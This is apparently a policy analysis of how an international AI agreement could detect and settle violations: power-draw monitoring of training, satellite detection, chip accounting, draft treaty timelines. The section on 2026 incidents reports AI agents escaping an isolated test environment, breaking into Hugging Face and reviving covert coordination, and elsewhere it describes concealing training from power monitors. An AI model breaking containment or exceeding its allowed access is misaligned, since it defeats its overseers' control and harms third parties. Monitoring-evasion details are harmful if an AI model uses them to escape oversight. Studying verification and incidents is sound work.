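The IAEA has kept the same significant quantities since 1977. Cochran disputes them, but physics determines how much plutonium a given weapon design needs, and that amount does not shrink every year. A similar table for AI would be wrong by a factor of nine after two years if the resources needed to produce a capability fell to a third each year.

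Nobody has agreed on what the AI table should measure, either. The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Their proponents disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and computation is only an indirect measure of capability. The lowest limit comes from a treaty whose drafters say they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Barnett wants governments to act early because there is no clear "point of no return", so they may learn that a model was dangerous only after somebody has built it. The same uncertainty could lead a more sceptical government to reject a strict limit.

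Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium, because a training run does not use them up and the violator can start another prohibited run after the first. An existing model is closer to a stock of low-enriched uranium, because much of the work needed to produce a prohibited model has already been done. A larger stock would have shortened Iran's breakout time, and starting from a capable model could likewise cut the time needed to produce a prohibited one from months to days.

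The comparison does not hold for model weights. If a state removes uranium, inspectors can weigh what remains and find that some is missing, but a thief can copy weights without changing the originals, so checking the originals would not reveal the theft. Barnett argues that a developer could not prove to other governments that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. He concludes that preventing a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than controlling it afterwards.

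The IAEA's method of planning for a well-prepared violator is still useful, but each estimate would need an expiry date. Planners would have to revise their estimates about every eight months if efficiency improved threefold a year, every three and a half months if tenfold, and every two months at MIRI's highest rate. Otherwise, the estimates would become more than twice as long as the time a violator actually needed. Planners would also have to allow for new chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which growth in computing capacity alone cuts the time a secret violator needs to catch up from 12 months to less than six within two years.

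An agreement could slow this decline by restricting research as well as training. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. These restrictions would be hard to enforce, because research on algorithms needs far less equipment than uranium enrichment, and much of it is also used for lawful products. Without restrictions on research, the agreement would have to keep lowering its limit on training runs, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

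## How soon monitoring can raise and settle a suspicion about AI

A large training run is hard to hide from someone metering the site's electricity. Roughly once a second, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, and power demand rises and falls with each cycle. An inspector with a meter on the supply cable might therefore notice a prohibited run within hours, long before it finished. Finding out what caused the reading would take longer, and most of the technical tools for doing that are not ready.

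### A rhythm in the power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm at a site that claims to be doing mainly inference (using finished models to answer requests). Inference also draws fluctuating power, but without a steady rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because one overheating chip or congested network link slows all the other chips, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

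Their method follows the beat as it moves. It cuts a 300-second recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a strong line that drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. During inference, the strong frequencies change abruptly. The method flags a recording if its score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of recordings pass when inference has replaced the large training run.

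It detected every run when the beat wandered moderately and 96% of runs when the beat wandered most. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98% of runs with a steady beat but only 23% of those with a moderately wandering beat. The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one they calculate p, roughly the share of honest recordings that score at least as high, and turn it into a multiplier:

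e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

At an honest site these multipliers average about one, so their running product is unlikely to become large. An alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, an honest site has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm, however long inspectors watch. A simulation of 2,000 honest days produced three false alarms. Because the comparison uses 5,000 honest recordings, the largest possible multiplier is about 35, so an alarm takes at least two windows, or ten minutes.

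Concealment slows detection. The most effective attempt hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 44% of those runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, longer monitoring would not have helped. In small-scale training, this concealment also required 93% more computation to reach the same result, so a run on a fixed number of chips would take nearly twice as long.

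All these detection rates come from simulated power traces. The team used real hardware, a single Nvidia A100 chip, only to measure how much concealment burdens the operator. The training simulation is based on published measurements of data-centre power, but nobody has checked it in detail against whole-site recordings, which are proprietary. The team devised the inference simulation itself and has not compared it with real traces.

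The method also detects any regular schedule, whatever causes it, and some lawful inference may follow a similar schedule. At a site allowed to train small models, inspectors might learn from the alarm only about work the operator has already declared.

### Measurements on real chips

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. In the hardest case of disguised training, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98%.

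That approach needs examples of prohibited work to learn from. The software in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learned only from declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On a single H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

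The result holds only if the declared work is recorded properly. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, which inspectors would notice. With another faulty recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by running known training as a test, but Kimpson found that this misses others.

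One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable for one chip, though a single alarm is very little evidence for estimating a rate. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with that rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals, as the study of whole sites does, and nobody has yet shown how well that works on real clusters. The sensors also have to sit beside the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably need to monitor continuously on site. A government that objects to occasional inspections is unlikely to accept continuous monitoring.

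### Sites that nobody has declared

A meter helps only at a site inspectors know about. To find other sites, they would probably start with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

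The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open-source test. Software identified every data centre above that size in a set of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Searching a whole country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The survey looked only for large sites, so a determined search could find more. Ownership is easier to trace. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times as many as the five-month training run in the previous section would use. They do not rule out that someone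 could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

None of these figures measures how soon a violation would be detected. The 10-megawatt limit describes what is visible in an image, not how soon an analyst would look at the right one. Builders normally install the cooling before the chips start running, so regular checks of construction sites might give inspectors months of warning. This estimate is inferred from construction times and would not apply to a violator who already had a suitable building.

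### From an alarm to an explanation

Suppose a meter at a declared site has raised an alarm. Inspectors now have to establish that the computation was training and that it exceeded the agreed limit. The simplest starting point is to count the chips and work out how much of their time the operator can account for:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours that inspectors have verified

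At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed limit, takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors would have to verify 99% of them to rule out a single run of that size. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 351 million chip-hours, almost five months of the whole site's time, and much rougher accounting would reveal it. A strict limit therefore makes a violation harder to detect and a suspicion slower to settle.

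According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Checking what the chips did is harder, because the operator writes the logs. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need the original code and data. Even if the work was declared honestly, the results may not match exactly, because computers can add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six causes of such mismatches in inference and propose a fairly simple remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers or using whole-number arithmetic.

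The harder problem is where to do the reruns. A company will not hand over its most valuable model to a rival government, so the reruns would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Baker and colleagues list such data centres among the things still to be built.

Energy readings cannot replace reruns. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra computation could lie behind an innocent-looking electricity total. The energy needed for one operation varies, so inspectors have to allow for a range, and undeclared work can fit inside it:

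hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about energy for declared work + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the chips' spare time. On A100 chips, the worst-case upper limit on hidden work was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. This limit is cautious, but a specific test schedule still hid at least 41%. The limit fell to about 6% when inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions.

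If that result carried over to 100,000 H100s, 6% of their peak capacity could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.7 years.

Inspectors can also learn about violations from employees, through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Neither needs new technology, and large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. Baker and colleagues say these methods could be in place soonest, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. They suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out.

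| Evidence | What it could establish | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | How much computation was possible | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Operator's logs | What the operator says the chips did | Companies keep logs, but inspectors have no reliable way to confirm them |
| Reruns of declared work | Whether sampled work took place as declared | No data centre that both sides trust |
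| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | Which programs ran | Still needs research, testing and installation |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of undeclared work | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of research. It estimated that engineers could design and test one of the more promising devices, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years. The 2026 power studies advance detection, but they do little to fill the gaps in the table.

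Baker and colleagues propose that if the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors should first ask for clarification and then apply the same methods more intensively to the site or people in question. The IAEA does much the same.

### What carries over from the IAEA

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asked whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states could have an AI equivalent. She considered the technical difficulty, the cooperation it would need, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready. She discussed three of the tools in detail.

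Krawec rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. Researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or developer. Such a database might raise a suspicion, for instance by linking a building permit to a large shipment of chips, but it could rarely settle one.

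Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, sometimes reporting monthly or quarterly when only yearly reports are required. AI developers already publish reports on their new models and could add summaries of the computation they used. Such reporting depends on the developers' goodwill, so it would be least useful against a developer with something to hide.

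The third tool is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant. An AI version would list the chips and other hardware in a data centre, and inspectors would need that list for the chip-hour calculation. Krawec rates its feasibility as currently low, because it requires a central body with the power to demand it. The obstacle is political, since data-centre operators presumably know what equipment they have.

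The IAEA's timetable would not work well for an AI agreement. The agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, so a 146-day training run could start and finish between two reviews. Inspectors can raise questions in the meantime, but an AI inspectorate would need people who could judge new evidence within days.

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that verifying AI capabilities, by contrast, requires an inspector as capable as the developer. This is a serious problem for an agreement that bans particular capabilities, but less so for one that limits computation, because inspectors can count chips.

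### How long the incidents of 2026 took to explain

Several security incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to explain what an AI system has done. None was a treaty violation, and the developers controlled most of the evidence.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models, running as agents that could act by themselves, got out of it and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The July dates in the table come from The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which draws on Reuters. The May date comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

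| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet during testing, and an OpenAI team notices | 46 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | 5 |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI employees find clues in internal logs | 7–8 |
| About 20 July | The two companies are in contact | About 9 |
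| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 46 |

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models in about a week, and a detailed public account followed within seven weeks. The IAEA has rarely been that fast. But OpenAI had the logs and was willing to publish what it found. Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker from its own evidence, as Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. A secret training run would have no such victim to make it public.

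The record looks worse if counted from May. Metz and Stone quote OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. In early July the company took offline and rebuilt the software service that the agents had misused. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents were using it to exchange messages again by 8 July. The Decoder reports that the company did not, by default, monitor the system used for such tests. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company had suitable safeguards but had not applied them to these tests. An inspectorate could make the same mistake by putting its best sensors only where it expects trouble.

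Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within weeks, they gave a useful account of more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents. They presumably depended on OpenAI for most of that record. An inspector could not count on a hostile developer to provide such a record.

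Other cases took longer to come out. Anthropic and Google both disclosed breaches during tests. Anthropic's dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency, and the company disclosed them on 30 July, three to four months later. The Australian government learned on 10 September that Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June, at least ten weeks earlier. These intervals run from the event to the disclosure, and the dates alone do not show when the developers first knew. But for an authority that has to wait for a developer to report a problem, they are a more realistic guide than the three seconds Kimpson measured in the laboratory.

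### Lasting traces and deletable records

Uranium particles lasted about seventeen years in Syria, and some evidence of a prohibited training run would also last. Buildings, chips and cooling equipment are hard to remove quickly, and suppliers keep their own sales records. But the records of what the chips did are mostly data, which an operator can delete in minutes. A chip probably keeps no lasting trace of an old training run, although this is an inference that the power studies did not test.

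Even an honest operator may delete the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data needed for reruns for a short time, perhaps only days, especially if inspectors find no discrepancies. This is meant to protect privacy, a reasonable concern because users' requests can contain medical records or state secrets. But a whistleblower may come forward months later, when there is nothing left to rerun. Operators could afford to keep the data longer, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. An agreement could require them to do so, in encrypted form on their own territory, and to stop all deletion as soon as a suspicion arises.

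The inspectors' own meter readings are the closest equivalent to uranium particles, because the operator cannot delete them. Years later, inspectors could still use them to show that a site had run for five months in a pattern that resembled training. To learn which model the site had produced, they would have to ask the operator, much as the IAEA had to ask Iran where the particles at Turquzabad came from. An agreement could reduce this problem by treating missing logs as a breach in themselves, just as paragraph 19 of the safeguards template lets the Board act when the IAEA cannot verify that nothing was diverted.

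Any estimate of how long it would take to settle a suspicion therefore rests largely on inference. If the developer cooperates and has kept its logs, settling it might take weeks, judging by the Hugging Face case. If a government refuses access or gives false explanations, the only comparable evidence comes from nuclear cases, in which the Board took between eight months and six years to reach a finding.

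## Fitting detection, settlement and response into the time available

An investigation that takes years cannot stop a training run that takes months. An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure than the IAEA's, or some way to make the violator's work take longer. Gan, an economist, modelled how much time governments would have to react, and found that this time shrinks even while everyone complies with the agreement.

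### A response window that shrinks

In the model, two countries pause the development of more capable AI at a point where the leader's systems can already automate machine-learning engineering. The follower is six months behind. Both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader stays idle until it finds out and restarts its own programme, or until the agreed pause ends. It will still be ahead when it restarts only if

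min(D + ℓ, R) < catch-up time

D is the detection delay, ℓ is the implementation delay (the time the leader needs to restart), and R is the time left in the pause. Suppose the leader needs four months to notice and two to restart, with two years left in the pause. The leader is then exposed for six months, which is safe if the follower needs twelve months to catch up.

The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that reach it from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

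catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If about 80% of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, u is 3.9 and catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

The full model also lets research speed up as computing power grows, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster.

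| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Gan concludes that a fixed response standard fails. Inspectors who always needed ten months to notice a violation would be in time at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before they noticed. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to tighten its goals on a schedule, or governments would have to end the pause sooner.

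The last column comes from a second part of the model, which calculates when both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of catching a violator within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan values a kept agreement at 2.5 for each country, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 for the violator and an open race at 1.0. With these values, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 32%. Neither government would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, because above that rate the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The rate needed for a 32% chance exceeds this ceiling after 18.9 months. The pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case, lasts five years.

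Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The limit falls to 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to restart, and to 10.9 months if it needs two.

In this model, a chance of detection high enough to deter a violator is still too low to reliably stop one. At a 32% chance of being caught, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Even at the ceiling of 0.056 findings a month, a violator who started on the first day would succeed about half the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either government would accept. These odds might be good enough for an agreement meant to keep two rivals level, but not for one meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a certain system.

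Gan calls the values illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model is pessimistic in treating being overtaken as a decisive loss, because a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first. Other assumptions are optimistic, such as the follower having less computing power than the leader. With equal computing power, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the baseline cost of monitoring.

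For a treaty designer, Gan's biggest omission is settlement time. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so there is nothing to dispute. A dispute would delay the restart just as slow implementation does. Interpolating between the table's values gives an estimate that an 86-day dispute would end the workable period at about month eight.

### A budget of 146 days

Gan's follower has to do research. A violator who already knows how to build the prohibited model, and has 100,000 H100s, needs only the 146-day training run. Suppose inspectors notice it after 30 days and countermeasures take another 30 to work. Then

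146 − 30 − 30 = 86 days for settlement

Both thirty-day figures are assumptions. A power meter at a declared site might raise an alarm within a day, while a hidden site could go unnoticed for the whole run. Thirty days is probably enough to cut off a data centre's electricity if its government cooperates, but much too short for trade sanctions to hurt.

| Procedure | Length | Fits in 86 days? |
|---|---|---|
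| Access dispute under the Iran deal | 24 days | Yes, with 62 to spare |
| North Korea, from formal request to finding | 51 days | Yes |
| Iran deal, from access request to restored sanctions | 89 days | No, by three days |
| Test-ban inspection at its maximum length | 130 days | No |
| North Korea, from first conflicting results to finding | 8–9 months | No |
| Second Iran investigation, to finding | About six years | No |

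The 24-day procedure only gets inspectors access to the site. They would have the remaining 62 days to work out what the chips had been doing and get a decision from the governments.

The time available shrinks as efficiency improves. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the same run takes 49 days a year later. Detection and response alone need 60 days, so no time is left for settlement. At that rate, the 24-day procedure stops fitting after about six months, or after about three months if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

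The time available also depends on utilisation and on where the violator starts. At the lowest utilisation assumed for ordinary training, the run takes 390 days, which leaves 330 days for settlement. But a violator who further trains an existing model may finish before the first alarm. Even day 146 is a generous deadline, because a nearly finished model may already have much of the prohibited capability, and anyone can copy it within hours.

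### Timetables in draft treaties

The most detailed timetable is in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The draft would create an international agency with an Executive Council of 15 governments.

| Step | Draft treaty | Earlier agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a complaint | 36 hours | — |
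| Explain the activity | 5 days | 10 days (chemical weapons) |
| Seek consensus before a majority vote | 24 hours | — |
| Give access to a suspected site | 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection | 108 hours after inspectors arrive (chemical weapons); 24 days after the request (Iran deal) |
| Decide whether there was a violation | No deadline | No deadline (chemical weapons, test ban) |

A complaint could lead to an inspection in about a week, which would fit within even the 49-day run. But the 24-hour rule for votes seems to have been written mainly for changes to technical limits, so the Council might take longer to decide on an inspection. The drafters chose five days for explanations because digital developments spread quickly, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* adds that even this may be too long. The drafters hope the process will be fast enough that governments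 wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

The decision, in the last row of the table, is the weak point. The drafters shortened every step up to the inspection but, like their predecessors, set no time limit for the decision. In Iran, most of the delay came after the inspectors had their results.

The draft does put a time limit on emergency changes. The agency's head can immediately lower the limit on training runs or on unmonitored clusters if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. An agreement could use the same rule for disputes: officials could act at once, but governments would have to confirm the action within a month.

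Proposals disagree most about withdrawal. *Article XV* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty requires 12 months' notice, to give the other members time to stop the departing state from building dangerous AI. During those months, the state must help the agency make sure that it cannot build such AI after it leaves. A state that has decided to leave is unlikely to help, but the others would still have a year's warning plus the length of the training run. Finke proposes four months' notice, which is meant to let members keep ahead of an outsider and is shorter than 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

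### Making the violator's work take longer

If a violator can gather only half as many chips, the run takes twice as long, and all the extra time can go to settlement. With 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, the run would take four years. Subtracting the time for detection and response leaves about 1,400 days for settlement, enough even for the three years the Board needed in the Syria case.

The draft treaty goes much further and would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be declared and monitored. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed limit for new models. But they could do 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model in about six months, so even the 16-chip threshold leaves a gap.

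The difficulty is finding every small cluster. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) discusses a version of the treaty with a limit of eight H100-equivalents and says that large data centres are probably easy to detect and small ones much harder. He hopes that most owners will obey the law, since eight H100s cost $200,000 to $300,000 and few individuals have them. Relying on this seems reasonable for companies, but it would not protect against a government hiding its own chips.

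A September 2026 proposal borrows the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal. It would set limits on AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to predict, and it is meant to give confidence that the team would actually need at least one year. Governments could permit a more capable model if they allowed fewer chips. The limits would tighten if somebody published a more efficient training method.

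This is the only remedy that gives governments the kind of time they have needed in nuclear cases, but it also requires the greatest sacrifices. Existing models may already be too close to the danger line for a two-year margin, and under the proposal developers might have to destroy some of them. As Barnett argues, nobody could prove that every copy was gone, and open models that people have already downloaded would limit how large the margin could be. The margin also wouldn't last without limits on research. If efficiency improved threefold a year and nobody adjusted the limits, a three-year breakout time would shrink to one year after twelve months and to four months after twenty-four.

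Gan's results suggest better security at the leading laboratories as a cheaper supplement. Halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Better security may therefore gain more time than slower chip deliveries, at least against a follower that depends heavily on other people's ideas. In the model, the window also stops shrinking if neither side's computing power grows, so a pause on new chips would remove the main reason to keep tightening the deadlines.

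### Detecting sooner

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors would walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this for their own purposes, so the scheme needs no new technology.

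Inspectors with that much access might learn of a prohibited run while people were still planning it, before the 146 days began. They could also settle a suspicion faster, since they would have the logs needed to explain it. None of the sensors in the power studies offers both advantages.

But the scheme covers only companies that the inspectors know about. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on sales records from chip makers, satellite images and electricity data. They are more confident than the evidence supports that these would reveal any large project. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. A government could also expel the inspectors. Choussat and Khoja's fallback is export controls and sabotage, but by then the agreement would already have failed.

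Earlier detection can add at most 30 days to the time available. With a 49-day run and a 30-day response, even instant detection would leave 19 days for settlement, too few for the Iran deal's access procedure.

It also brings more false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 sites, and each site has a 1% chance of a false alarm every month:

200 × 0.01 × 12 = 24 false alarms a year

If one violation occurred every two years and inspectors caught each one, about 2% of alarms would be real. Weekly checks with the same 1% error rate would produce 104 false alarms a year. The IAEA can keep false alarms rare partly because its checks are a month or more apart.

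The workload is manageable if inspectors settle each case quickly. With 24 false alarms a year, between five and six would be open at any time if each took 86 days to settle, compared with one or two if each took 24 days. But the draft treaty limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so false alarms alone could use up the quota for a country with most of the world's data centres.

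### Acting before every question has an answer

A violator gains from a long dispute only if the chips keep running. An agreement could therefore suspend the suspected cluster while the investigation continues. Settlement time then drops out of the sum, and the condition becomes

detection time + time needed to suspend < length of the run

If detection took 30 days and the draft treaty's procedure took another week, the chips would stop on day 37, a quarter of the way through the 146-day run. The investigation could then take years, and the violator would get no closer to a finished model in that time.

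Refused access is the safest ground for a suspension because it is easy to establish. The agreement could presume a violation if a government missed the deadline for access, and lift the suspension when the government opened the site. Another ground, modelled on paragraph 19 of the safeguards template, could be a finding that the inspectorate was unable to verify compliance.

*Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this a general rule. Operators would have to power off AI hardware whenever the agency judged its methods inadequate to verify how the hardware was being used, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. The burden of proof falls on the operator, so a violator could not benefit from missing evidence. But with today's verification methods, applying the rule strictly could shut down most of the world's big data centres, even if nobody suspected them of a violation.

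A milder measure is to cut the links between chips. Large training runs depend on constant communication between groups of chips, as Scher explains, while inference barely needs it. Article VII lets the agency restrict these links to tell training from inference, and the same restriction could serve as a temporary measure during a dispute. The site could keep serving its customers, while a large training run would slow severely. The run might not stop altogether, because researchers are getting better at training over slow connections.

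All of this works only where inspectors can reach the hardware or the government complies. Some proposals would give each party a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any party could halt it by withholding the key. Finke assumes that no such system will exist, which seems prudent given the state of the technology. Without one, a hostile government could ignore a suspension order.

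### Wrongful shutdowns and false accusations

If each of the 24 false alarms led to a 24-day shutdown, the 200 sites would together lose 576 days of operation a year, or 0.8% of their total. With 86-day shutdowns, they would lose 2.8%. That is a modest loss for the world as a whole, but a three-month shutdown could ruin the company affected, and hospitals or power companies might depend on its data centre.

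Governments could also abuse the procedure. An accusation that automatically halts a rival's largest cluster would be an easy way to slow a competitor, and an inspection would be a chance to look inside. The draft treaty has some protection against this. A majority of the Council must approve each challenge inspection, and inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. Both the accuser and the accused must also accept the inspectors, which protects secrets but would allow the accused to stall. To address this, the drafters propose agreeing on lists of acceptable inspectors in advance.

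An expert panel with a deadline could reduce the remaining risk. The inspectorate could suspend a cluster on its own authority for ten days, while a small panel of engineers examined the evidence and decided whether to extend the suspension. If the panel did not decide in time, the suspension would end, provided the operator had given inspectors the access they requested. This would let an honest company end the suspension by granting access, while preventing a dishonest one from waiting for the deadline to pass. At 24 false alarms a year, the ten-day suspensions would take up about 0.3% of operating time.

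Governments would have to appoint the panel before any dispute arose, because choosing arbitrators under the safeguards template can take two months. They would also have to trust it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends a jointly trusted panel for a related task, testing claims that a violator could evade the monitoring. That panel could keep its methods secret but would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. A panel that had already measured each sensor's false-alarm rate would be much better placed to judge an actual alarm in ten days.

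Ten days may still be too few for a hard case, so the panel should probably decide only whether the evidence justifies keeping the chips off for another month, and leave the question of guilt to the Council.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Governments can respond faster to a finding if they decide on the penalties before any violation. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. He warns that a system that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". By that standard, most economic penalties are too slow to stop a 146-day run, though they can deter a government from starting one. Only cutting off the chips, the power or the network would stop the run in time.

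In Gan's model, the other country responds to a violation by restarting its own development. It can do this quickly and without anyone's permission, but the threat has to be believable. In the baseline example, restarting is worth more than waiting (1.0 against 0.6). When Gan instead uses the much higher risks of catastrophe from the underlying scenario, the leader prefers to wait, and no amount of monitoring deters a violator for the first 6.1 months of the pause. The threat to restart is therefore less reliable when a race would be more dangerous.

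The draft treaty allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, to be used only after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

This would probably be the fastest response available, and the threat of it might deter a violator more than any vote. But each government would judge for itself whether the evidence was credible, and no review can reverse an air strike on an innocent site. Israel was right about the Syrian reactor in 2007, but with 24 false alarms a year, governments acting alone would eventually be wrong. The promise not to retaliate also seems unlikely to hold if the target belongs to a nuclear power.

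### Why fast and accurate inspection may not be enough

Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports an international AI inspectorate and thinks the supply of AI chips is easier to monitor than nuclear material. But he points out that the IAEA had good access and wide credibility, that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, and that war came anyway. Inspectors may establish the facts and still be unable to make governments agree on a response.

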